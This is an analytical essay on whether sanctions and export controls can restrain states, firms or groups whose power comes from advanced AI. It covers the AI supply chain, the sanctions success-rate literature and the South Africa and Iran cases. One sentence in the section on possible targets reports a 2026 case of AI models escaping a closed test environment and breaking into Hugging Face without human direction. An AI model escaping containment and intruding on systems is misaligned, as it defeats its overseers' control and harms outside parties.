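# Can economic coercion constrain states and other actors whose power comes from advanced AI?

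## What economic coercion is and what an AI-powered actor depends on

Economic coercion means threatening or imposing economic costs to make another actor change its behaviour. *International Economic Sanctions* (Iacoviello, 2025) traces the practice to 432 BCE, when Athens restricted trade with the neighbouring city of Megara, and cites a count of more than 500 active sanctions cases in 2023. A newer question is whether such pressure can restrain a state, company or group whose power comes from advanced AI.

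Opinion is divided partly because the same facts support both answers. Training and running the best models takes a great many specialised chips, which only a handful of firms can make. American limits on chip sales already keep China's total AI computing power far below that of the United States, according to Goujon, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) in *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy*, a study from the research firm Rhodium Group. But they also rate Chinese models as level with those of the United States and its partners, and they warn that Beijing could retaliate by cutting off Western manufacturers' supplies of magnets, batteries and refined minerals. There is also an older doubt about sanctions, unrelated to AI. Iacoviello concludes that sanctions do economic damage, but that turning that damage into political success is far harder.

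### The tools

In economic coercion, the sender applies pressure to the target. Sanctions withdraw, or threaten to withdraw, normal trade or financial relations for a political purpose. An embargo is a sanction that bans all trade. A tariff is a tax on imports. Governments mostly levy tariffs to shelter domestic industry or raise revenue, but threatening one can also serve as coercion. Financial measures freeze a target's assets, shut it out of capital markets or cut its banks off from payment systems. An export control is a legal rule that forbids sending listed goods, software or know-how abroad without a licence.

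Secondary sanctions reach further because they penalise third parties that keep trading with the target. When the United States left the nuclear agreement with Iran in 2018, many of the penalties it restored applied to foreign firms, including some with no American presence, as Farrell and Newman (2019) note in *Weaponized Interdependence*.

### Changing a decision and limiting a capability

Pressure can restrain an actor by changing what it decides. The sender makes a policy so expensive that the target prefers to drop it. The pressure has worked if the target gives up the policy, or never adopts it, because of the cost, regardless of how much damage was done. A threat may be enough, without any interruption to trade. But the target needs a reason to think that compliance will bring relief. Iacoviello points out that a target that expects the sanctions to stay whatever it does has no incentive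 to comply and will put its effort into adaptation and evasion.

Pressure can also work by denial, which means withholding goods, technology or services so that the target is less capable, whether or not it changes its mind. Denial has worked if the target has less of the capability, or gets it later, than it would have if the sender had kept selling, and if the delay is long enough to be useful to the sender. A target may keep improving even when denial works, but more slowly than it would have otherwise. Nobody can directly observe how fast it would have improved if the sender had kept selling.

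The American chip rules for China belong mostly under denial. Iacoviello sees little expectation that Washington will lift them in the foreseeable future, whatever Beijing does. Mary Hossier's *Why the United States Needs Economic Coercion Doctrine* (2026), written for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, borrows three terms from military planning. Compellence forces an adversary to reverse something it has begun, deterrence keeps it from starting, and shaping arranges markets and institutions in advance to reduce vulnerability. Hossier cites CNAS's view that the chip controls make more sense as shaping and deterrence than as short-term compellence. A later CNAS study of 20 American campaigns, *Hit It with Your Best Shot* (2026), puts technology denial in its own category and recommends that governments define victory and failure before they begin.

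The two routes can conflict. A bargain needs a believable offer to lift the restrictions, but denial lasts only while they stay in place. For example, a government that vows never to sell its best chips to a rival can no longer believably offer them in a bargain.

A campaign may also achieve neither. After Italy invaded Ethiopia in 1935, the League of Nations restricted Italy's access to credit and arms, but not to oil. The Italian economy suffered, but Italy pushed for self-sufficiency and continued the war.

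### Where leverage comes from

Either route works only if the target needs something the sender can withhold. Albert Hirschman's 1945 book *National Power and the Structure of Foreign Trade* gives the classic account of how trade gives a state power. Through the supply effect, imports let the state build up stocks and strengthen itself. Through the influence effect, the state gains power over a partner because it can threaten to stop the trade. The influence effect grows with how much the partner gains from the trade and how hard the partner would find it to replace. Suppose a small country sends half its exports to a large neighbour, and those goods make up one per cent of the neighbour's imports. Both governments know that stopping the trade would hurt both countries, but the small one far more.

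Hirschman wrote when international finance lay in ruins, as the economist Barry Eichengreen observes at interest.co.nz, so he said little about finance, which is now a major arena of pressure. His argument about trade has lasted better. Ernest Liu and David Yang have built a framework that tests it on modern data. Harvard Gazette's *When global trade is about more than money* (2025) reports their finding that China has outsized influence over its trading partners, while the United States has less than the size of its economy would suggest. That finding covers trade in general, but for chips the imbalance runs the other way. *Geopolitics of AI*, from the research institute Epoch AI, puts China's exposure to semiconductor supply shocks at 2.7 times that of the United States.

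Farrell and Newman add another factor, the shape of the network in which countries trade. Firms gain by joining the provider that everyone else already uses, so business concentrates in a few hubs. Banks did this with SWIFT, a cooperative near Brussels that carries payment messages. It served 22 countries in 1977 and more than 200 by 2016, with some 11,000 institutions. Legal authority over such a hub gives a state two powers that market size alone does not. The state can read what passes through the hub, which Farrell and Newman call the panopticon effect, or shut others out of it, which they call the chokepoint effect.

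A state can use a hub on its soil for coercion only if it has laws and agencies that can give the hub orders. The US government could require American internet companies to hand over data, but in Farrell and Newman's account it lacked the domestic institutions to make them cut other states out of the network. When the hubs are in several countries, those countries have to act together. This matters for AI chips, whose makers depend on Dutch machines, Taiwanese factories and Korean memory.

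The importance of any single chokepoint is debatable. CNAS ranks chokepoints below the overall balance of economic strength between sender and target, because that balance also determines how the target can retaliate. Chokepoints also weaken over time. *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026) adds switching costs, inventories, and the time needed to qualify new suppliers and build new capacity to the usual measure, market share. A sender with 90 per cent of a market has less power if rivals could enter within a year.

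### The AI supply chain, stage by stage

Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, measures concentration across most of the chain with the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index, which also goes back to Hirschman's work of 1945. The index is the sum of the suppliers' squared market shares, multiplied by 10,000. A single supplier scores 10,000, and four equal suppliers score 2,500. American competition authorities call a market highly concentrated above 1,800. The table gives Akimitsu's figures, most of them for 2024 or 2025.

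| Stage | Who holds it | Index |
|---|---|---|
| Gallium production | China, 99% | 9,804 |
| Rare-earth processing | China, 90% | 8,100 |
| Graphite processing | China, 93% | 8,649 |
| Extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines | ASML (Netherlands), 100% | about 10,000 |
| Chip design software | Three firms, 74% | 2,030 |
| Leading-edge chip fabrication | Taiwan, 92% | not available |
| Advanced packaging | TSMC (Taiwan), 90% | 8,100 |
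| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, 100%; the largest has about 57% | 4,174 |
| AI accelerators | Nvidia, about 86% | not available |
| Cloud infrastructure | Three US firms, 63% | 1,410 |
| Use of frontier models | Largest developer, 19% | about 1,150 |

China's hold on minerals comes more from its refineries than from its ore. Gallium, a metal used in some chips, occurs in trace amounts in aluminium ore, and plants recover it as a by-product. Germany, Hungary and Kazakhstan stopped producing it when cheaper Chinese gallium arrived. Other countries could therefore rebuild capacity if they had years to do it and some protection from a price war. Rare earths are harder to replace, because the obvious substitute for a rare-earth magnet is about a tenth as strong.

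These minerals are cheap relative to the products made with them, so a supplier can do far more harm by refusing to sell them than by raising their price, as China has already shown with its mineral controls. Akimitsu explains this with the standard result that a one per cent rise in the price of an input raises the cost of the product by θ per cent, where θ is the input's share of total cost. If gallium were a thousandth of the cost of a chip, to take an invented figure, doubling its price would raise the chip's cost by a tenth of a per cent, whereas losing the gallium altogether would stop production.

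The United States and its partners are strongest in chipmaking. Lithography machines print circuit patterns on silicon wafers, and only ASML makes the extreme-ultraviolet kind that the most advanced chips need. Fabrication plants, mostly TSMC's, turn the wafers into processors. Packaging then joins a processor to stacks of fast memory to make an accelerator, the chip that trains and runs AI models. The table's 92 per cent share for Taiwan is based on a 2021 study and is probably too high now that TSMC also produces in Arizona. Nvidia's share could soon be out of date too. Epoch AI's *AI chips* estimates that quarterly shipments of the TPU, a partial rival that Broadcom supplies to Google, doubled in computing power between the second and third quarters of 2026. Still, customers who leave Nvidia may have to rewrite software and retrain engineers, which adds to the protection Nvidia gets from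 its hardware lead.

Most finished chips go into American data centres. Epoch AI estimates that since 2022 the United States has received 72 per cent of the world's AI computing power and China about 10 per cent, including the chips China makes itself. The gap in ownership is even wider. Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute* calculates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71 per cent at the end of 2025. Its *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* puts Chinese companies' share at just over 5 per cent, excluding smuggled chips.

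Electricity is an awkward fit as a chokepoint because a foreign government can rarely shut down a rival's domestic grid. Countries that burn imported fuel can still be quite vulnerable. Just Security's *Combatting AI Coercion and the Unexpected Climate Dividend* cites the disruption of the Strait of Hormuz during the conflict with Iran. In the United States, the limits on electricity supply are mostly domestic. A typical new generator waits about five years for a grid connection, up from less than two in 2008, and data centres could use 6.7 to 12 per cent of the country's electricity by 2028. Goujon and colleagues judge that China leads in electricity.

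The supply of AI models looks competitive by developer but concentrated by country, since no single developer has a fifth of the usage but nearly all the important ones are American or Chinese. In Akimitsu's sample for 2025, Chinese organisations released 79 of 164 frontier models and American ones 68. Chinese open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, accounted for about 66 per cent of activity in July 2026 on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many different models. OpenRouter is only one platform, and neither count measures which models are strongest. For coercion, whether a model can be downloaded matters more than how strong it is, because no supplier can take back a model that a user already has.

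Money comes last in the chain and pays for the rest of it. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* reports that annual capital spending on AI is approaching $1 trillion. Estimates of American private investment in AI in 2025 range from $159 billion (Just Security) to $285.9 billion (Stanford's AI Index, quoted in Shimabukuro 2026). The AI Index figure is about 23 times the Chinese total, but the real gap is probably smaller because private investment excludes state funding. Customers are also a weak point for China. Its six leading AI firms earn about a tenth of what the American developers OpenAI and Anthropic together earn from AI, and Goujon and colleagues argue that China will benefit from its strengths in devices and connected industry only if foreign markets stay open.

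### Who the target might be

The leading AI states, currently the United States and China, are the hardest targets for economic coercion. Each controls stages of the AI supply chain that the other needs, can afford to look for substitutes, and can retaliate. The United States designs the best accelerators but relies on Asia for fabrication, memory and packaging.

Most other states rent or import their AI, and a sender can cut them off quickly. In mid-2026 an American export-control directive led Anthropic to shut down access to Fable 5 within days of the model's launch. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) describes how businesses using different cloud platforms all lost the affected models at once, because the legal duty fell on the developer. The US government then made exceptions for trusted partners. A sender can use such selective access to bargain. The United Arab Emirates, for example,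 has accepted conditions in its AI partnership with the United States.

A company depends on its suppliers and on the government whose laws it must follow. OpenAI and Anthropic do not own most of the chips they use. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*, OpenAI rents mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, and Anthropic from Amazon and Google. Companies can also use economic coercion themselves. *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech and Its Implications* (2026) points out that firms can ration scarce capacity or refuse to serve certain customers and countries.

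A small group, such as a criminal gang or a faction inside a laboratory, has no exports to block. If it runs an open-weight or stolen model, it needs chips or a cloud account, electricity and some money. A sender would have to put pressure on it through whoever provides them.

An AI system acting for itself would have much the same needs. Denial would mean switching off its machines or closing its accounts. Imposing costs to change its decisions is less straightforward, because it assumes that the system has aims the costs would affect. Goujon and colleagues mention a 2026 case in which OpenAI models escaped a closed test environment and, without human direction, broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. This falls well short of an AI system having its own chips and money.

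## When a threatened cost produces a concession, and how often it does

A government threatened with sanctions has two futures to compare. It can keep the disputed policy and live with the sanctions, or give the policy up and hope that the sanctions end. A simple inequality sums up the choice. The target concedes when

q × s × C > V + R

where the letters stand for:

- C, the cost of the sanctions to the target if they last
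- s, the chance that the sender sustains them
- q, the chance that conceding really ends them
- V, the value to the target of the disputed policy
- R, the harm the target suffers from looking weak

A target that resists keeps V but expects to lose s × C to sanctions. If it concedes, it loses V and suffers R, and there is still a 1 − q chance that the sanctions continue as before. Conceding therefore reduces its expected loss from sanctions by q × s × C but adds a loss of V + R.

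Suppose C is 20, s is 0.8 and V + R is 14. If the target is 90 per cent confident of relief, the left side is 0.9 × 0.8 × 20 = 14.4, which is just enough for it to concede. If it is only 50 per cent confident, the left side is 8 and it resists, even though the sanctions are equally harsh. If the target fully trusted the sender's promise, it would concede at any C above 17.5. At 50 per cent confidence, C would have to exceed 35, which is twice as much.

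The same stubbornness that makes a government's threat believable can make its promise of relief hard to believe. Congress wrote the American embargo on Cuba into law in the 1990s, which, as CNAS points out, limited what later presidents could offer. That pushed s towards 1 and q towards 0. In the example above, raising s to 1 while q stays at 0.5 brings the left side only to 10. *The Global Sanctions Data Base* (Yalcin, Felbermayr and colleagues, 2025) finds that governments seldom lift sanctions. This doesn't prove that q is low, since many of those targets never conceded anything, but it gives a target little reason to expect relief.

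C is also harder to raise than it looks. It includes only future costs, because a target can't recover past losses by giving in, so C falls once the target finds other suppliers. The cost also has to reach the people who decide. Pape (1997), in *Why Economic Sanctions Do Not Work*, argues that even unpopular rulers can often shift the burden onto their opponents, and that nationalism makes many societies willing to endure considerable hardship before they give in to foreigners. If so, harsher sanctions can raise R along with C.

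### When the disputed policy is a lead in AI

Whether a target concedes depends heavily on what the sender demands. A lead in advanced AI is probably worth far more to its holder than a political prisoner is to the government holding him, which gives up something of limited value by releasing him. The same models serve commerce and the armed forces, so V includes some of the country's security. Laboratories also use their models to build the next ones, so a lead given up this year may be hard to win back.

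A lead also gives its holder bargaining power. A target that gives up its lead will be weaker in the next dispute, and the sender will then have less reason to keep its word. A higher V therefore tends to come with a lower q. If V + R doubles to 28 in the earlier example and s stays at 0.8, C has to exceed about 39 when the target is 90 per cent confident of relief, and 70 when it is 50 per cent confident. If C stays at its original 20, no promise of relief would be enough, because even q = s = 1 gives only 20, which is less than 28.

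These numbers are invented, and the real V depends partly on what a government believes. One that sees AI as just another export industry will value leading much less than one that expects AI to decide the next war. How close a government is to its goal may also matter. CNAS compares Libya and North Korea, dictatorships that both sought nuclear weapons and had reason to fear an American attack after the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Libya was still years from a weapon and gave up its programme, while North Korea was much further along and kept going. There were other differences too, since Libya's ruler faced threats at home and needed foreign equipment for the oil industry. Still, the comparison suggests that pressure on an AI programme is more likely to work before the programme has delivered much.

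However, V is the value of the particular policy in dispute, not of AI as a whole. A country could let inspectors into a data centre, or stop selling models to a foreign army, and still keep most of its lead. If the sender offers to slow down as well, the target loses even less, because its rival is no longer racing ahead. Narrow or reciprocal demands could therefore succeed where a demand to fall behind would not.

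### Rivals who expect another conflict

In *The Sanctions Paradox* (1999), Daniel Drezner argues that a target's response to sanctions depends on whether it expects further conflict with the sender. If the two governments expect to clash repeatedly, whatever the target concedes today will make the sender stronger next time, which raises V. Giving way once may also invite further demands, which raises R. An ally has much less to fear on either count, so the same sanctions should extract more from an ally than from a rival.

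A sender that expects more disputes with a rival is more willing to impose sanctions, because hurting the rival is useful in itself even when the sender gains little else. It hesitates to sanction an ally for so little gain. The paradox in Drezner's title is that governments are most willing to sanction the targets least likely to give way.

Two Cold War episodes fit the theory. Britain called off its invasion of Egypt in 1956 partly because the United States was withholding support for the pound. Twenty years later South Korea dropped its plan to buy a French plant for reprocessing nuclear fuel, which could have given it material for a bomb. The United States had pressed it to do so, in part by threatening civilian nuclear cooperation and the alliance. South Korea is a rare example of a state abandoning a strategic technology under pressure, but it could rely on American protection afterwards.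 Neither the United States nor China would have such a protector if it gave up its position in AI.

The statistical evidence for the theory is mixed. *Determinants of Sanctions Effectiveness* (Bapat, Heinrich and colleagues, 2013) lists four earlier studies of hostile pairs of states. Three of them, including Drezner's, found that sanctions did worse between adversaries, and one found no significant effect. Results for allies are more contradictory. Some studies found that sanctions between allies had more success, some found less, and some found no difference. In their own tests, Bapat and colleagues found no systematic effect of either rivalry or alliance.

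That doesn't refute the theory. Drezner's claim is partly about the size of concessions, which a yes-or-no measure of success doesn't capture. Bapat and colleagues also identified rivals from lists of enduring rivalries, which may be a poor guide to what two governments expect of each other. The theory's logic seems sound for the United States and China, which expect further disputes, but the data are too weak to say how much that expectation reduces the chance of a concession.

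### The dispute over success rates

The best-known success rate comes from a project that Gary Hufbauer and Jeffrey Schott founded in 1982 at what is now the Peterson Institute for International Economics. They and Kimberly Elliott scored each case from 1 to 4 on how far the sender got what it wanted, and from 1 to 4 on how much the sanctions contributed. They multiplied the two scores and counted any result of 9 or more, out of a possible 16, as a success. A case can therefore count as a success if the sender got part of what it wanted and the sanctions contributed substantially, even if military force also contributed.

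The 1990 edition of *Economic Sanctions Reconsidered* found success in 40 of 115 cases, which it reported as 34 per cent. The third edition (Hufbauer, Schott and colleagues, 2007) extended the list to 174 cases between 1914 and 2000 and still found success in about a third. Senders succeeded about half the time when they wanted a modest change of policy, but about 30 per cent of the time when they wanted to impair a rival's military potential, which is closer to the goal of restraining an AI power.

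Pape went through the 40 claimed successes and kept five, which brought the rate down to about 4 per cent. To pass Pape's test, the target had to concede a significant part of what the sender demanded, after the sender threatened or applied sanctions, and there had to be no more credible explanation for the change. Pape's reasons for rejecting the other 35 were:

- in 18 cases, force settled the dispute directly or indirectly
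- in 8, there was no evidence that the target had made the concession
- 6 were not economic sanctions as Pape defines them
- 3 were impossible to determine

The disagreement mattered for policy. In December 1990 Hufbauer and Schott told Congress that sanctions would probably drive Iraq out of Kuwait, but that history suggested this would take one to two years. The United States and its allies went to war the following month, before the prediction could be tested.

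Elliott answered Pape in 1998 in *The Sanctions Glass*. She mainly argued that the project had asked whether sanctions contributed to an outcome, usually alongside other measures, while Pape was asking whether they could achieve it alone. If sanctions weakened a government before troops arrived, the case could reasonably count as a success under the first standard and a failure under the second. She also disputed Pape's reading of individual cases. She did not argue that sanctions were a reliable substitute for war, and according to the 2007 edition, few people still believe they are.

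Elliott's distinction accounts for much of the gap between success rates of a third and a twentieth. Pape's recount could also only lower the rate, because it re-examined the claimed successes but not the 75 failures. But Pape's question is more relevant to a sender facing a nuclear-armed AI power, because that sender can't easily threaten an invasion if sanctions fail and so has to rely mostly on economic pressure. Neither figure is a fair measure of denial. Pape explicitly treats efforts to weaken an opponent's military capacity as economic warfare, with a different test of success.

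Cooper Drury's *Revisiting Economic Sanctions Reconsidered* (1998) reanalysed the project's data to see which conditions were associated with success. According to a summary by Bapat and colleagues, high costs to the target mattered, but Drury found no significant effect from an alliance between the two sides, their relative power, the sender's own costs, the target's dependence on trade with the sender, or whether the sender was the United States. The result for trade dependence counts against the simple view that leverage comes from trading a lot. It matters less for chips, where a small volume of trade can be very hard to replace.

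### Why threats that work leave nothing to count

A selection effect distorts all these rates, because the cases we observe are not a fair sample of all cases, and recoding them can't fix this. A target that knows it can't bear the sanctions has good reason to give way as soon as the sender threatens them. The sender then has no need to impose anything, so a researcher who collects only imposed sanctions will miss the case. The targets left in the sample had already heard the threat and decided to resist.

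In a hypothetical set of 100 sanctions threats, the target concedes at once in 40 cases and the sender backs down in 10. The sender carries out the other 50 threats, and 10 of those targets eventually concede. Someone who studies only the imposed sanctions will find a success rate of 20 per cent (10 of 50), but the rate across all 100 threats is 50 per cent.

The Threat and Imposition of Economic Sanctions (TIES) data were designed to deal with this. The version that Bapat and colleagues used has 888 cases from 1971 to 2000 in which a government threatened sanctions, imposed them, or did both. They defined success generously, counting any case in which the target gave way completely or partly, or the two sides negotiated a settlement. The data also include trade disputes, which Pape left out because he thought they reveal little about more ambitious political goals.

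After excluding non-state targets, Bapat and colleagues had 842 cases. Senders made threats in 664 of them and imposed sanctions in 510, including 178 without a prior threat. So 332 of the threats, exactly half, never led to sanctions. Some of those ended with the target giving way and others with the sender losing interest, so one half is not the success rate of threats. A list of imposed sanctions would omit all 332 cases, including those in which the target gave way.

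The same effect can distort conclusions about what makes sanctions work. Bapat and colleagues give the example of rewards for compliance, such as aid or trade concessions. If an attractive enough reward settles a dispute before sanctions are imposed, the disputes that reach sanctions will be those where the reward was too small. Researchers who study only imposed sanctions could then wrongly conclude that rewards don't help.

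Some of the cases missing from the datasets count against coercion, because senders avoid threats that they expect to fail. If governments have rarely tried to make a powerful rival give up something vital, it is probably because they thought it hopeless. A success rate taken from the disputes they did choose would then be too optimistic for a dispute over a lead in AI. The missing cases that favour coercion bias the rate in the other direction, and there is no good way to tell which bias is larger.

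The Global Sanctions Data Base, the largest collection of cases, excludes threats. Its fifth release has 1,794 cases from 1950 to the end of 2025. Its compilers sort sanctions by nine kinds of objective, from ending a war to restoring democracy, and give each objective one of five outcomes: total success, partial success, negotiated settlement, failure or ongoing. One case can therefore succeed at one aim and fail at another. According to VoxEU's *The Global Sanctions Data Base*, the definition of sanctions includes measures meant to constrain a target as well as those meant to change its behaviour, so the data mix denial with coercion.

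The database's founding paper, *The global sanctions data base* (2020), reports that the success rate rose until 1995 and has fallen since. Sanctions may have become less effective as governments used them more often and found it harder to stop using them. Part of the fall could also be because recent cases have had less time to succeed. With so many cases still open, any overall success rate depends heavily on whether ongoing cases count as failures.

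### Which conditions survive testing

Researchers have proposed many conditions for success, and most of the findings contradict each other. Bapat and colleagues suspected this was partly because each study reported only one or a few statistical models. A factor can look important in one model and seem unimportant when the researcher adds another variable. So they took 18 factors from the literature and ran every possible combination of them, 262,143 models in all. They did this for threats, for imposed sanctions and for the two together.

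In the table, "strong" means that a factor's direction stayed the same and the factor was statistically significant almost regardless of which other variables were in the model. "Weak" means that the direction was consistent but the factor was not significant in roughly half of the models.

| Factor | Success of threats | Success of imposed sanctions |
|---|---|---|
| High cost to the target | Higher (strong) | Higher (strong) |
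| Action through an international institution | Higher (strong) | Higher (strong) |
| High-stakes issue | Higher (strong) | No clear pattern |
| Rewards for compliance | Higher (weak) | No clear pattern |
| Restrictions on exports to the target | Lower (weak) | No clear pattern |
| Financial sanctions | Lower (weak) | Higher (weak) |
| Several issues in dispute | Lower (weak) | Higher (weak) |
| Target depends on trade with the sender | No clear pattern | Higher (weak) |
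| Sender and target are rivals | No clear pattern | No clear pattern |

Only two factors hold up at both stages: the cost to the target and the involvement of international institutions. The first supports the left side of the inequality and is encouraging for a sender that controls something as hard to replace as an advanced chip. The second is harder for a sender to use, because in the UN Security Council, the obvious institution, the United States and China can each veto sanctions against itself. Yalcin and colleagues describe how Russia used its veto in 2023 to protect other governments from UN measures. A coalition of willing states is still possible, but Bapat and colleagues found no systematic benefit from simply having several senders.

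Threats did better on high-stakes issues, which include weapons proliferation, military behaviour and attempts to destabilise a regime, even though V should be large in these cases and threats should fail. Senders may be more determined over such issues, which would raise s, or they may issue these threats only when they expect to succeed. When Bapat and colleagues combined threats with imposed sanctions, the relationship between high stakes and success turned weakly negative. The table is weak grounds for expecting threats over AI to succeed, because its yes-or-no category for high stakes groups a lead in frontier models with many smaller disputes.

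Bapat and colleagues don't claim to have shown causation. For example, an institution may back sanctions mainly when the target is already isolated, so the isolation, rather than the institution's support, could be producing the concessions. The test also treats each factor separately, so it could miss conditions that matter only in combination.

### How rarely the target is a great power

Large datasets are also limited for this subject because most sanctions fall on weaker states. African countries are the most frequent targets in the Global Sanctions Data Base. Great powers appear too, but they provide less evidence than their number of entries suggests. Yalcin and colleagues define a case by the separate official documents or media reports that record it, so a single confrontation can produce many cases. In 2022 alone, senders imposed 25 sanctions regimes on Russia, all in response to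 the same war.

The 2026 CNAS study has only 20 cases, but more of them involve powerful targets. Its author, Emily Kilcrease, judged whether each American campaign achieved its stated goal, then rated it separately on 11 criteria. Two concern strategy: whether the goals were realistic and whether military force backed the campaign. Six concern how the government built the campaign: whether it had a real chokepoint, tied relief to the target's behaviour, influenced the target's political incentives, won over allies, won over other countries, and enforced the measures properly. The other three are international legitimacy, the cost to the American economy, and whether the campaign eroded future American leverage.

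Kilcrease rates five campaigns as successes, six as mixed and nine as failures. These counts don't show how often such campaigns generally succeed, because Kilcrease chose the cases partly to include different levels of effectiveness. Kilcrease also credits a campaign if its goal was met by other means. Venezuela's rating, for example, rises from failure to mixed after 2025 mainly because American forces removed its president.

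The study's findings on relief fit the concession inequality best. The United States negotiated relief in return for changed behaviour in four cases. Three succeeded, one against South Africa and two against Libya, over terrorism and over weapons. The fourth had mixed results. In another 12 cases, the pressure had no real link to what the target did. Only one of these succeeded, the AI and chip controls on China, which the United States used to delay technology without asking for a concession. The remaining success, the pressure on Iran before the 2015 nuclear agreement, was partly linked to relief.

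Force was at least an option in the Iran case and both Libyan ones, which leaves South Africa as the only success at changing a government's behaviour without it. These ratings call for some caution because one person, in consultation with other experts, rated both the outcomes and the criteria. Someone who knows that a campaign worked may be more inclined to conclude that it influenced the target's incentives.

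Seven of the 20 campaigns targeted China, Russia or the Soviet Union. The table gives CNAS's ratings for those seven on the criteria closest to the inequality.

| Campaign | Outcome | Chokepoint | Relief tied to behaviour | Effect on target's incentives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cold War technology embargo | Mixed | Partial | No | None or harmful |
| Chinese telecoms restrictions | Mixed | Yes | No | None or harmful |
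| AI and chip controls on China | Success | Yes | No | None or harmful |
| Sanctions on Russia | Mixed | Partial | No | None or harmful |
| Export controls on Russia | Failure | No | No | None or harmful |
| Tariffs on China, 2018–2025 | Mixed | Partial | Yes | Partly helpful |
| Tariffs on China, 2025 onwards | Failure | Partial | Partly | None or harmful |

Even these seven cases are not independent, since four concern China, most of them overlapping in time, and two concern Russia's war in Ukraine. The sample is far too small to support a percentage, but it suggests that Washington has seldom offered great powers a real bargain. The poor record of concessions may therefore reflect a lack of offers as well as the strength of the targets.

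The tariffs of 2018 to 2025 came closest to such a bargain. The United States tied tariff relief to commitments that China made in the Phase One trade agreement, but CNAS finds that the deal did not lead to lasting changes in Chinese behaviour. When Washington raised tariffs again in 2025, it often reversed them because China threatened to retaliate. Phase One was mostly about purchases of American goods and rules for foreign business, which China could concede far more easily than its position in AI.

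## South Africa, Iran and Russia: how economic pain did or did not change policy

CNAS counts the pressure on South Africa and the pre-2015 sanctions on Iran as successes, but not the later sanctions on Iran or those on Russia. All three countries had serious economic trouble while under pressure, so that alone can't explain the different results. The results depended more on who inside the country suffered the economic harm, whether those people could influence the government, and what the government expected to get for conceding.

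### South Africa's embargoes and its debt crisis

South Africa's National Party introduced apartheid, a legal system of racial segregation, in 1948. Foreign governments wanted South Africa to end apartheid, leave South-West Africa (now Namibia) and stop its military operations in neighbouring countries. In 1963 the United Nations called for voluntary embargoes on arms and oil. Britain and France agreed only in part and kept selling South Africa weapons for its external defence. In 1977, after a brutal crackdown on student protesters, the UN made the arms embargo compulsory. The oil embargo stayed voluntary, partly because the United States opposed tightening it.

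Neither the oil embargo nor the arms embargo did South Africa much economic harm. The country stockpiled oil, found other sellers and made fuel from coal. The arms embargo gave the government a reason to build up its own arms industry, and by the 1980s the state company Armscor was exporting artillery. But the embargo left a lasting gap in the most advanced equipment, such as combat aircraft, which were much harder to replace. Over Angola in the late 1980s, South Africa's ageing French-designed jets met newer Soviet-built fighters, and the air force had nowhere to buy anything comparable.

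Serious economic pressure on South Africa began after a revolt at home. A new constitution in 1984 again shut the Black majority out of power, setting off waves of protest that the government met with force and a state of emergency. South Africa financed itself with short-term foreign loans that it had to renew regularly. In 1985 foreign banks began refusing to renew them, and the government suspended repayment of much of its foreign debt. CNAS stresses that the banks were worried about getting their money back and were not trying to end apartheid.

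American sanctions came mostly afterwards. President Reagan preferred quiet diplomacy and imposed only limited measures in 1985, under pressure from Congress. The next year Congress passed the Comprehensive Anti-Apartheid Act over his veto, banning new American investment in South Africa and many imports from it. Reagan and the British prime minister, Margaret Thatcher, continued to block stronger measures at the United Nations.

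By then the economy was in poor shape. Segregation wasted labour, and unemployment among Black South Africans reached 60 per cent at times. The government was also paying for a large military and for self-sufficiency projects, some of which it had started because it feared sanctions. CNAS cites an American government audit that found growth largely stagnated after the new sanctions, but the loss of foreign credit would have slowed growth anyway. The campaign to make foreign companies leave did little direct damage. Most American firms had sold their South African operations by 1988, but usually to local buyers who kept the businesses running with the same staff.

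### What ended apartheid

F. W. de Klerk replaced the hardliner P. W. Botha as president in 1989. In February 1990 he legalised the African National Congress (ANC), the main opposition movement, and freed its leader, Nelson Mandela. Negotiations followed, and Mandela became president in 1994 after the first election open to all races. Mandela often said sanctions were instrumental in ending apartheid.

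The order of events suggests that the revolt mattered more than sanctions. The government would still have faced an uprising and a debt crisis without sanctions. But if there had been no uprising, the banks would probably have gone on lending, and Congress would have been less likely to override Reagan's veto. The revolt therefore caused much of the economic pressure. CNAS also gives sanctions a secondary role and thinks their strongest effect was political and psychological, because they added to South Africans' sense of isolation and to investors' belief that things were getting worse.

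The end of the Cold War helped too. Washington had long tolerated the apartheid government as a partner against Soviet influence, but it had less and less need for one. The South African government also had less reason to fear the ANC, which had received Soviet support. By early 1990, when de Klerk freed Mandela, communist governments had fallen across Eastern Europe and Cuban troops were leaving Angola. CNAS refers to the fall of the Soviet Union, but that came almost two years later.

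Sanctions tied economic relief to specific reforms, which neither the revolt nor the Cold War could do. A bank that had left because of the violence might have come back once the police had restored order. The 1986 act made that harder, because its conditions for relief included Mandela's release. President George H. W. Bush lifted most of the act's restrictions in 1991, after concluding that South Africa had met the conditions. The government therefore had good reason to expect relief if it reformed, which is one of the conditions set out earlier for a concession.

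South Africa also gave up six nuclear weapons it had built in secret. In the 1970s the United States had stopped supplying fuel for its research reactor, but South Africa was already building an enrichment plant and went on to make its own weapons-grade uranium. De Klerk ordered engineers to dismantle the bombs soon after he took office, and he revealed their existence in 1993. He said the bombs were meant to deter Soviet-backed forces and that this threat had receded. The outgoing government may also have preferred not to leave the weapons to its successor. A wish to rejoin the world economy probably played some part, but the main sanctions were about apartheid.

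### Iran up to the 2015 nuclear agreement

From 2006 the UN Security Council demanded that Iran suspend uranium enrichment, which can produce fuel for power stations or material for bombs. Early sanctions focused on officials and organisations involved in the nuclear programme. From 2010 the United States targeted the oil trade. Oil and gas provided 70 to 80 per cent of Iran's export earnings and about half or more of government revenue, and funded the nuclear programme.

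The American measures worked mainly through foreign companies. A 2010 law threatened to penalize firms that invested in Iranian energy, and most of the large Western ones left. A 2012 law threatened banks that handled oil payments through Iran's central bank. It exempted countries that significantly reduced their purchases of Iranian oil over time, so American officials could negotiate gradual cuts with China, India, Japan, South Korea and Turkey. They also made sure Saudi Arabia and other producers had spare oil to sell, to avoid a jump in prices. Other measures restricted the tankers and insurance that Iran needed, and cut Iranian banks off from SWIFT.

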